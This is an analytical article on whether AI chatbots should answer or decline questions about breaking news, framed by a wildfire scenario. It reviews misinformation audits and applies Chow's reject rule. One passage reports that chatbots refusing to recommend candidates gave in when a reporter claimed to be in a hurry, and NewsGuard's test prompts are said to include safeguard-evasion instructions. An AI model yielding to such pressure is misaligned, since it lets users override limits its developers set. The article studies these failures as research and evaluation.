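The salting experiment is closer to the assistant's situation because it tested advice to one person about one decision. Its findings on probabilities support telling the resident how likely the road is to be closed, as well as what to do. But the students received accurate probabilities and learned each night whether the roads had frozen, and a resident in a fire may have neither.

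A chatbot can also cry wolf by attaching the same caution to every answer, which a siren can't do. If it tells residents to check with the county whether its information is two minutes or two hours old, they will usually find the check unnecessary and may then skip it when a road has just closed. The aid that advised salting on 56 nights out of 60 had a similar fault, because its advice barely distinguished dangerous nights from safe ones.

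## How do chatbots handle news that is still breaking?

In August 2024 the leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of test prompts about false claims in the news. A year later they answered every prompt, but the share of replies repeating the false claim had risen from 18% to 35%, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda and other unreliable pages.

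### More right answers as well as more wrong ones

The headline rate does not count replies that correctly debunked the claim. These make up the remainder, so they rose from 51% to 65%. The table adds coverage and selective risk, calculated from the published figures, and includes NewsGuard's June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots (NewsGuard, 2025).

| Audit | Debunked the claim | Repeated the claim | No answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
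|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 69% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 88% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% | 35% |

False replies nearly doubled, but the share of answers that were false (selective risk) rose only from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a "fail rate" that counts both false replies and non-responses, which fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots became more useful depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

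For every hundred prompts, the chatbots gave 31 more answers than in 2024, with 14 more debunks and 17 more false replies. If nothing else changed, 55% of the extra answers were wrong, about twice the error rate of the answers chatbots were already giving. That would mean the chatbots had mostly been declining the prompts they would have handled worst.

But at least one chatbot got worse for another reason. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but gave false replies to 47% of prompts a year later, according to The Decoder. It had never declined, so the extra errors can't have come from answering prompts it used to avoid. Claude gave false replies to 10% of prompts in 2025, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that its rate hadn't changed in a year. These comparisons are rough because each chatbot was tested on only 30 prompts, so 47% is 14 replies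 and 10% is three.

### Ten false claims, asked three ways

For NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts create these 30 prompts by picking ten false claims that are spreading online and asking about each one in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The analysts then class each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

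Some critics object that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers that real people, including propagandists, use chatbots in these ways. That is a fair reason to test all three types of prompt, but averaging the results mixes two different harms. A person who asks a leading question may end up believing something false, whereas a propagandist who asks for a fake article already knows it is fake.

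Under these definitions, a chatbot's refusal to write propaganda counts as a non-response unless the chatbot also debunks the claim. Some of the 31% in August 2024 may therefore have been refusals rather than abstentions. If so, the chatbots were less cautious about facts in 2024 than the figure suggests.

The claims also change from one audit to the next, so a higher rate may partly reflect harder claims. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That is lower than in August 2025 but almost the same as in June 2025, so August may have been an unusually bad month. NewsGuard's summary doesn't divide the other replies into debunks and non-responses, so it's unclear whether the chatbots had become more accurate or had gone back to declining to answer. NewsGuard named only two versions,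 ChatGPT-5 in August 2025 and ChatGPT-5.2 in January 2026.

Chinese chatbots did worse on claims about China, failing to debunk 53% of them, according to NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* (2026).

### Questions about the day's news

NewsGuard chooses claims that are likely to cause trouble, so its rates don't show how often chatbots get ordinary news wrong. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured this over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took articles from six regional services of BBC News, in six languages, and used an AI model to write 25 multiple-choice questions for each service about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with web search each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 responses.

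| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The best earlier systems scored in the low 80s on a comparable test in 2024. But picking one of five options is easier than answering from scratch. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's test in April 2026 without the options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

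Most errors came from searching rather than reasoning. The researchers used three AI models to sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. In another 33%, it had found a source on the right subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but an English-language industry site put the figure at 10% to 12%, and a chatbot answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because the reasoning is correct but the source is the wrong one. All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with at least 89% for every other service.

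The wildfire assistant could easily make a similar mistake. It might find a real report about Canyon Road from the previous day, or about a road with the same name in the next county, and summarise it accurately. A resident who clicked the link would see that the page supported the answer.

These scores probably overstate how well the chatbots would do in a crisis. A county road page may be harder to find online than a BBC article. Some AI companies don't use BBC pages because the BBC restricts access to them, but other outlets often carry the same facts. More importantly, a journalist had already established and published every answer, so the test doesn't cover the first hour of an emergency, when nobody has yet confirmed anything. The main test also gave the chatbots no option to decline, so it can't show whether they would have known when to do so.

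### Noticing a false premise and still answering wrongly

Suzgun and colleagues measured the weakness with false premises that Stanford HAI describes. They changed one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article had given a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that chose 53% was wrong.

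The researchers scored each model on whether its reasoning pointed out the false premise and on whether its final choice was right.

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% it would have got by guessing.

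Grok must have chosen the correct answer at least 11 times without noticing that the question was misleading. Suzgun and colleagues credit its search, which often found the facts anyway. For example, a model that searches for a Heritage Foundation figure and finds none can reasonably choose "insufficient information" without noticing the problem. This works only when the search finds the right pages, so it might fail with a different kind of mistake.

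Claude, by contrast, detected the false premise in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so in at least 32 cases it chose a wrong option despite detecting the false premise. The researchers suggest that it failed to find the correct facts or chose an answer that contradicted its reasoning.

The format of the test may explain some of this gap. A helpful person would reply that the figure was 53% but came from the Center for Progressive Reform. That is more useful than "insufficient information", but a model that reasoned this way and then picked 53% would score zero. In an ordinary conversation, the user would see the correction. Even when the final answer is wrong, a reply that questions the premise gives the user a reason to check, which is especially important for a resident who believes a rumour that the road has reopened.

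GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, which is harder to excuse. The researchers caution that they tested only 100 questions in English, all altered by one method, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it affects real users.

### Propaganda, compared with a search engine

Later chatbots did better in a test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. NPR did not name the versions tested. Researchers asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. All six pointed out the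 mistake when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

This test was easier than NewsGuard's usual audit because it included no malicious prompts. Some of the stories were also months old, so fact-checkers had time to debunk them. The improvement from 65% in August 2025 may therefore have little to do with better models.

The comparison with search engines is more informative, since people who don't ask a chatbot will probably search instead. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. That standard is generous to search engines, because a reader may well click the one bad link on a page of good ones. Chatbots still failed less often. But the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but when a summary appeared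 on Microsoft's Bing, it usually failed to debunk the story.

A Google spokesperson objected to the method, telling NPR that many of the "failed" responses "provided useful context and links for people to learn more for themselves", and that such queries are rare. The first objection has some merit for the debunking rates. A reply counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so one that began badly and ended well counted as a failure. But a caveat near the end of a long reply may be little use to someone who has stopped reading. The objection matters less for the comparison with search, which counted only replies that never challenged the story. Google is also right that the questions were unusual, so their failure rate is weak evidence about everyday use.

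Chatbots also depend on what others have published, and in the first hours of a crisis, questionable sources are often plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are inaccurate more often under these conditions.

### Denying something that really happened

All of NewsGuard's test claims are false, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by denying everything. In January 2026, two chatbots denied a real event. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity suggested that any reports of it probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

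WIRED described these errors as expected behaviour, because a model's training data stops at a certain date, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. On 5 January, two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers concluded that the errors more likely came from how ChatGPT decides when to search.

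Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Software uses the wording and context to determine whether to search, and it can wrongly classify a question as one the model can answer without searching. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so had given it fewer resources. A single retest can't rule out other differences between the two dates, but Suzgun and colleagues found that turning search off lowered accuracy on US and Canadian news by 31 to 46 percentage points.

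Without a search, ChatGPT had no evidence either way about the previous few hours. It could have told the user that it had found no record of a raid but hadn't checked the day's news. Instead it treated the lack of a record as proof that nothing had happened. In a fire, an assistant making the same mistake would tell a resident that Canyon Road hasn't closed because it has no record of the closure. The more surprising an event is, the more likely a model with outdated information is to label it a hoax, so this failure is most likely with news that people urgently need to confirm. An audit that tests chatbots only on false claims will miss this failure, and a company that tuned its chatbot to such an audit could make it worse.

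British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) found that chatbots both accepted fakes and rejected things that were true. Over five months, they recorded 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Most involved images or videos, which the other audits hardly cover. Several models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real, and Grok accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

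Chatbots repeated some errors even after Full Fact had published a correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro accepted the fake picture of Earth as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a 2025 march for one held in May 2026. These cases don't show how often chatbots are right, but they suggest that publishing a correction online isn't enough to make every chatbot answer correctly.

### Wrong answers about voting

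Election rules also change, differ from place to place and come with deadlines. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven AI services, using questions people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

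About one in three of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This can be more harmful than giving too early a date, because voters may miss the real deadline and lose their vote. McKenzie, who assessed chatbots' answers for an earlier Utah test in KSL's *AI bots, ballots and the best sources for reliable election information*, made a similar point about an election date that was two days early. After another chatbot returned only an error message, McKenzie told the broadcaster, "I would rather no answer than a wrong answer."

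Gardner reports that the services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An overall accuracy rate would not show this difference, which affects people who may have fewer other places to ask.

McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had run part of the study through an API, a connection meant for software developers. The non-profit said it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

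Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a chatbot's answers through an API and on its website can differ greatly. Before German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch found that between 45% and 60% of Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate. The model was also unreliable on Gemini's website, but Google blocked election questions there so effectively that ordinary users would have seen few of its errors.

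That kind of blanket caution seems to have eased. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more willing to answer questions about the midterms. Nix also reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That rate is higher than Gardner's partly because it includes incomplete answers. Chatbots could reduce the harm by sending people to official sources, but States United Democracy Center (2026) found that they directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

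Companies also tell chatbots not to recommend candidates, which is a refusal rather than an abstention. Bot Mutiny describes NPR's own test, in which all five chatbots refused at first, but four listed suitable candidates after two or three prompts, in most cases once the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. People in a real emergency are also in a hurry, so a limit that fails under time pressure would be least dependable then.

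### The best chatbot depends on the test

Chatbots' accuracy rankings change from one audit to the next, so no chatbot is clearly the safest choice for news. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that ChatGPT had the best accuracy score, at 91%, and Grok the worst, at 57%.

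The table shows the share of answers that were wrong in each test. For Forum AI, it is the accuracy score subtracted from 100%.

| Test | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, August 2025 (The Decoder) | 10% | 40% | 17% | – |
| Same-day news, February 2026 (Suzgun and colleagues) | 10% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| News with a false premise, February 2026 (Suzgun and colleagues) | 54% | 81% | 45% | 30% |
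| Forum AI, May 2026 (Statement) | 41% | 9% | 25% | 43% |
| Voting rules, October 2026 (Gardner) | 33% | 10% | – | – |

(The February rows are for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.)

Grok did best in both February tests and worst in Forum AI's, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Model updates may explain some of this, since OpenAI released at least one newer version of ChatGPT between the first test and the last. The tests also measure different skills. Finding a figure in that day's BBC report depends mostly on search, while a question about voter registration may require the chatbot to choose between this year's rules and last year's.

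Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Gardner found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all types of election question, while Pew Research Center describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which 81% of 3,000 answers about the news had some kind of problem. Either figure alone could mislead a reader about how often chatbots are right.

The newest versions named in these audits are ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies have since released newer models, which may well make fewer mistakes. But a better model can still retrieve the wrong page or fail to search, and when an event is minutes old, there may be no correct page to find.

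## When is a possibly wrong answer better than no answer?

In the first minutes of an emergency, an assistant often has to choose between an answer that may be wrong and no answer at all. Engineers had a rule for this kind of choice long before chatbots existed. In a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of IBM studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed letters. When the machine's confidence in a letter was low, it could "reject" the letter, sending it for a second scan or to a human inspector. This prevented some mistakes, but it also held back letters that the machine would have read correctly. Chow's rule sets the confidence below which the machine should reject.

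### Deriving the rule

Let *b* be the value of a right answer, *c* the cost of a wrong one, *a* the cost of giving no answer, and *p* the chance that the answer is right. On average, answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c, and silence is worth −a. Answering is therefore better when:

p × b − (1 − p) × c > −a

Collecting the terms in *p* gives p × (b + c) > c − a, so the assistant should answer when:

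p > (c − a) / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Only the ratios between the three costs matter, so the units can be anything.

Suppose a right answer about Canyon Road is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9. If the resident can easily ring the county, silence costs nothing and the threshold is 0.9. If the county line is down and she has nobody else to ask, silence costs 2 and the threshold is 0.7. Now suppose the assistant's answer has an 80% chance of being right. Giving it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than 0 but better than −2. The assistant should stay silent if she can reach the county and answer if she can't, although its evidence is the same in both cases. (Even in the second case the answer does harm on average. It just does less harm than silence.)

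Chow also showed that if the confidence estimates are correct, a system with a threshold of 0.9 will be wrong in at most 10% of the answers it gives. But as the threshold rises, the system withholds more right answers for each wrong one it prevents. Answers that only just reach a threshold of 0.7 are right seven times in ten, so withholding them loses seven right answers for every three wrong ones prevented. At 0.9, it loses nine right answers for every wrong one.

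In practice, nobody knows these quantities exactly, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out. Rough estimates may be good enough. With *b* at 1 and *a* at 0, doubling the cost of an error from 9 to 18 raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.95, and halving it lowers the threshold to 0.82. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the system doesn't need an exact probability either, only whether it is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the system answers whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

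Biased probabilities are a more serious problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. For language models, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring scheme based on the same rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and "I don't know" scores zero. Declining therefore scores better on average than answering when the model's chance of being right is below 85%, but the scheme doesn't ensure that the model estimates that chance accurately.

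OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. That order is sensible, but it is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1 for how confident a model must be before it answers. To choose a threshold, a designer also has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

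### Three questions in one emergency

Chow's formula treats all errors as equally serious. This may be reasonable for printed letters, but in a crisis, a wrong answer to one question can be much more serious than a wrong answer to another. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of the rule in which the penalty for declining, and therefore the threshold, varies from case to case.

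Suppose the wildfire began with an attack on a power station, and residents ask the assistant three questions. The harms and probabilities below are only illustrations.

| Question | Right answer (b) | Wrong answer (c) | No answer (a) | Threshold | Chance of being right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canyon Road open? (county line down) | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Answer |
| How should I treat this burn? | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Answer |
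| Who carried out the attack? | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Decline |

Someone with a burn will probably do something about it whether or not the assistant answers, and a home remedy such as butter could make it worse, so not answering is fairly harmful. First-aid advice also doesn't change by the hour, so a real assistant might well be more than 80% sure. By contrast, hardly any resident needs an answer to the question about the attack in the next hour, and a wrong name could bring an angry crowd to an innocent person's door. Most of that harm would fall on somebody who never used the assistant.

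With a single threshold of 0.9 for the whole crisis, the assistant would wrongly say nothing about the road or the burn, and wrongly name a culprit. On these figures, the three mistakes lose 3.1 in value, about three times the value of a right answer. No other single threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to allow the answer about the road also allows the accusation. The assistant should answer the questions about the road and the burn but decline to name a culprit, even though it is most confident about the culprit.

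Two wrong answers to the same question can also do different amounts of harm. If the assistant wrongly calls the road closed, the resident loses thirty-five minutes, which might score 2 for harm, compared with 9 for wrongly calling it open. When she can ring the county, the assistant needs to be 90% sure to say "open" but only 67% sure to say "closed".

However, minimising harm in this way can lead the assistant to lie. If she has no other source, by this calculation the assistant should say "closed" even when the road is 75% likely to be open. Residents who later saw the road clear would learn to ignore the assistant. It could protect her just as well by telling her that the road is probably open but the north road is safer.

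A single fixed threshold still has advantages. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to behave, that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a user to manipulate. If an assistant lowers its threshold in emergencies, people will pretend to be in one, much as NPR's reporter got voting recommendations from chatbots by pretending to be in a hurry. But Anthropic also acknowledges that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. A short published list of question types, each with its own threshold, would probably keep most of the predictability and avoid the worst mistakes.

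### The cost of lost trust

A wrong answer can also do harm later, because a resident who notices it may ignore right answers. Suppose this later harm is 5 for each noticed error, on top of the immediate 9. The total harm from a wrong answer about the road is then 14, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.93 for a resident who can ring the county, and from 0.7 to 0.8 for one who can't.

This adjustment is less secure than it looks, partly because abstaining may also reduce trust. If each unanswered question means a loss of 0.5 in future reliance, a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold falls from 0.93 back to 0.9.

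In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses from an AI system to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were right and some were false. In four of the five groups, some were non-answers, which stated that the system was unable to answer and sometimes gave a reason. People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with non-answers. False answers came in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than right ones. Giving a reason, such as a lack of information, raised average satisfaction with non-answers from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare, but made no clear difference when they were frequent.

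Yet people's overall rating of the system did not differ detectably between the groups. Only people with a strong need for definite answers gave lower ratings to systems that declined. People also judged the answers of a system that sometimes declined to be no more accurate than those of one that never did. The experiment suggests that a non-answer annoys people but has little effect on their general opinion of the system. However, the participants were in a single session with nothing at stake, and in real life an annoyed user can stop asking.

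The penalty of 5 doesn't account for the trust that right answers can build. If a user gives successes and errors equal weight and sees every result, an answer raises their trust on average whenever its chance of being right is higher than their current trust. For example, if a user's trust is 0.8, an answer that is 85% likely to be right tends to increase it. Taking trust into account therefore moves the threshold for answering towards the accuracy the user already expects, which can mean answering more often.

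Counting only the errors that people notice gives a company an incentive to make errors harder to notice. Suppose residents notice one error in ten, and the company ignores the harm and lost trust from the rest. The average penalty for an error then falls from 14 to 1.4, and the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.58. The company could lower the threshold further by hiding more errors, such as by leaving out the time of the county's last update or never issuing corrections. A designer who includes trust in the calculation should penalize every error as though the user had found out about it.

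Losing trust isn't always harmful, though. If a resident thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time, an error that lowers her trust makes her safer. Penalizing the assistant for that drop would reward it for keeping her mistaken. Both companies' documents favor trust that a system deserves. OpenAI describes trust as something an assistant earns, partly by being open about its uncertainty. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic argues that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as these systems become more capable and influential. It seems better to set the threshold for answering by comparing the harm from answering with the harm from staying silent, and to count a loss of trust only where it leads people to reject good advice.

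### Waiting, searching again and handing over

In Chow's machines, rejecting a letter only delayed the decision until someone looked again. An assistant can do the same. Suppose it is 80% sure that Canyon Road is open and the resident has no other source, so answering now is worth −1. Another search would take a minute, at a cost of 0.2, and has a 60% chance of finding a fresh county report. With that report, the assistant's answer would be 98% reliable and worth 0.8. If the search finds nothing, the assistant can still give its original answer. On average, searching first is worth:

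0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−1) − 0.2 = −0.12

This is much better than answering at once. Searching would be worthwhile unless the loss from the delay exceeded about 1.1. If the fire is so close that waiting for the county's next update would cause a loss of 2, the assistant should answer with the information it has.

OpenAI gives similar guidance. Its models should try to search for missing information before asking the user, and should weigh the harm a mistake could do against the harm of delay. Sometimes asking the user is the quickest way to improve an answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts both a guess and a bare "I can't answer that" as violations, and wants the assistant to ask for the name of the medication. In the fire, asking which Canyon Road the resident means might take five seconds and prevent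 an answer about the wrong county.

A model can also pass the question on. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a problem themselves and handing it to a stronger system. They used mathematics and science problems, for which a stronger system often gives better answers. But a larger model with the same hour-old road page would be little help to the resident. She needs the assistant to pass her question to somebody with newer information, such as a county dispatcher.

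A later answer, like a correction, helps only if the assistant can alert the resident. Until then, she also needs to know that the assistant hasn't confirmed anything.

### When everyone gets the same answer

The threshold for answering doesn't change just because a thousand people ask the same question. If they all get a right answer, the total benefit is 1,000, and if they all get a wrong one, the total harm is 9,000. Both are a thousand times what they are for one person, so the threshold is still 0.9.

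The threshold rises if the harm from a wrong answer grows faster than the number of people who receive it. A thousand cars at one roadblock could trap each other and block the fire engines, which might raise the harm per person from 9 to 24 and the threshold to 0.96. But if the assistant instead tells all thousand residents to ring the county, the line will jam and most of them won't get through. If this raises the harm of silence from 0 to 2, the threshold falls to 0.88, so a designer who allows only for shared errors will set it too high.

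### The case for caution

A wrong answer can be worse than none because it stops people looking for the right one. A resident who gets no answer about Canyon Road knows she still has to find out, so she may watch for smoke or ring a friend. If she is wrongly told that the road is open, she gets into the car without checking. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which an AI persona invented answers to about half of the unanswerable questions, and people accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases.

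Commercial pressure also favours answering. Companies use people's ratings to train chatbots, and if people prefer a false answer to no answer, as Nahar's participants did, this training can teach a chatbot to guess. The rise in coverage in NewsGuard's audits is consistent with that. Designers may need to push chatbots towards caution just to offset this pressure.

Models also seem to decline less often than their instructions imply. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Under Chow's rule, a model should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least 0.7. A model that judged its chances accurately and followed this rule would be wrong in at most 30% of its answers, but GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5% of the answers it gave to questions about obscure facts. It must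 have overestimated its chances or failed to follow the payoffs. Either way, a designer who wants a threshold of 0.7 may have to ask for a higher one.

Caution reduces errors. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested 11 language models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed the facts it needed, scored its confidence in each one and answered only if the average score was at least 0.9. Every model improved. Overall, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions, when the models had to answer, to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of questions. In a smaller test with 300 open-ended questions, wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, and the models answered 83% of questions.

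In the same experiment, about 69% of the questions the models declined were ones they had got right when they had to answer, so they gave up roughly 2.2 right answers for each wrong one they avoided. If a right answer does 1 unit of good and silence does no harm, declining is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does more than 2.2 units of harm. If silence does 2 units of harm, a wrong answer has to do more than 8.6. By that standard, these models' caution would be only just worthwhile on the road question when the county line is down.

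### The case for coverage

A resident who gets no answer still has to decide what to do, and may turn to a worse source. If she asks a neighbour who is right with probability *r*, and acts on what he tells her, the assistant's silence is worth r × b − (1 − r) × c. This is the same expression as for the assistant's answer, with *r* in place of *p*, so the assistant should answer whenever *p* is greater than *r*, regardless of the values of *b* and *c*.

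The two thresholds for Canyon Road fit this pattern. Setting the penalty for silence at 0 is equivalent to assuming that people could turn to another source that is right 90% of the time. Setting it at 2 is equivalent to assuming that the other source is right 70% of the time. If the only alternative is a neighbour who is right 60% of the time, the assistant should answer when it is 65% sure, even though about a third of those answers will be wrong. The danger of the road doesn't change this threshold, because the neighbour's mistakes are just as dangerous.

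High stakes alone therefore don't justify silence. If all three harms become a hundred times greater, the threshold for answering stays the same. It rises only when a wrong answer becomes more harmful and silence doesn't. OpenAI's advice to be more cautious when the stakes are high suits the question about the attack better than the one about the road.

In an example from Zong and colleagues, someone who has been in an accident asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who knows the law only from television should admit to not knowing. But a friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Neither friend is an expert, but an answer is reasonable when the friend has some relevant experience and there is no one better to ask.

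Anthropic takes a similar view of its own chatbot, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks of harm. However, a company may not weigh the two equally. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" among the goals it has to balance, and a publicised wrong answer probably threatens that licence more than not answering does.

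Encouraging a model to be cautious can also make it withhold too many correct answers. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and a small Llama model answered only 0.2%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. When they told it the payoffs, asked it to state its confidence and gave it some principles about honesty, it answered 56% of questions and kept 81% of its right answers.

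Whether the version that answers less often is impractical, as Zong and colleagues say, depends on the penalties for wrong answers and for silence. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and silence loses none, GPT-5 mini loses about 35 points per hundred questions when it answers 29% of them, and 144 when it answers 56%. Under that scoring, it would do best to answer none of these questions, which were deliberately obscure. The case for answering more often is much stronger where a model is usually right and the alternatives are poor.

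We mostly have to guess how poor people's other sources are when an assistant doesn't answer. NPR's comparison of chatbots with search results suggests that sending people to a search engine isn't always safer, though a search for a local road might lead to the county's page. Nahar's participants had no other source, so their ratings don't show where people go after a non-answer.

An assistant that declines to answer can also direct the resident to a better source. If it gives her a working number for the county, she may reach a source that is right 98% of the time, and declining is then better even when the assistant is 95% sure of its own answer. If it can only tell her that it doesn't know, she may ask the neighbour instead.

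## Can language models tell which questions they should decline?

A confidence threshold helps only if a model is more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones. Most models are, but sometimes only slightly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares models' answers to factual questions with whether they declined the same questions when allowed to. On one set of questions, GPT-4o declined 85% of those it had got wrong, but also 65% of those it had got right, which reduced the share of its answers that were wrong from 36% to about 20%. Gemma 4 31B declined 17% of the questions it had got wrong and 14% of those it had got right, so declining hardly improved the accuracy of its remaining answers.

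### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such guesses to two stages of training.

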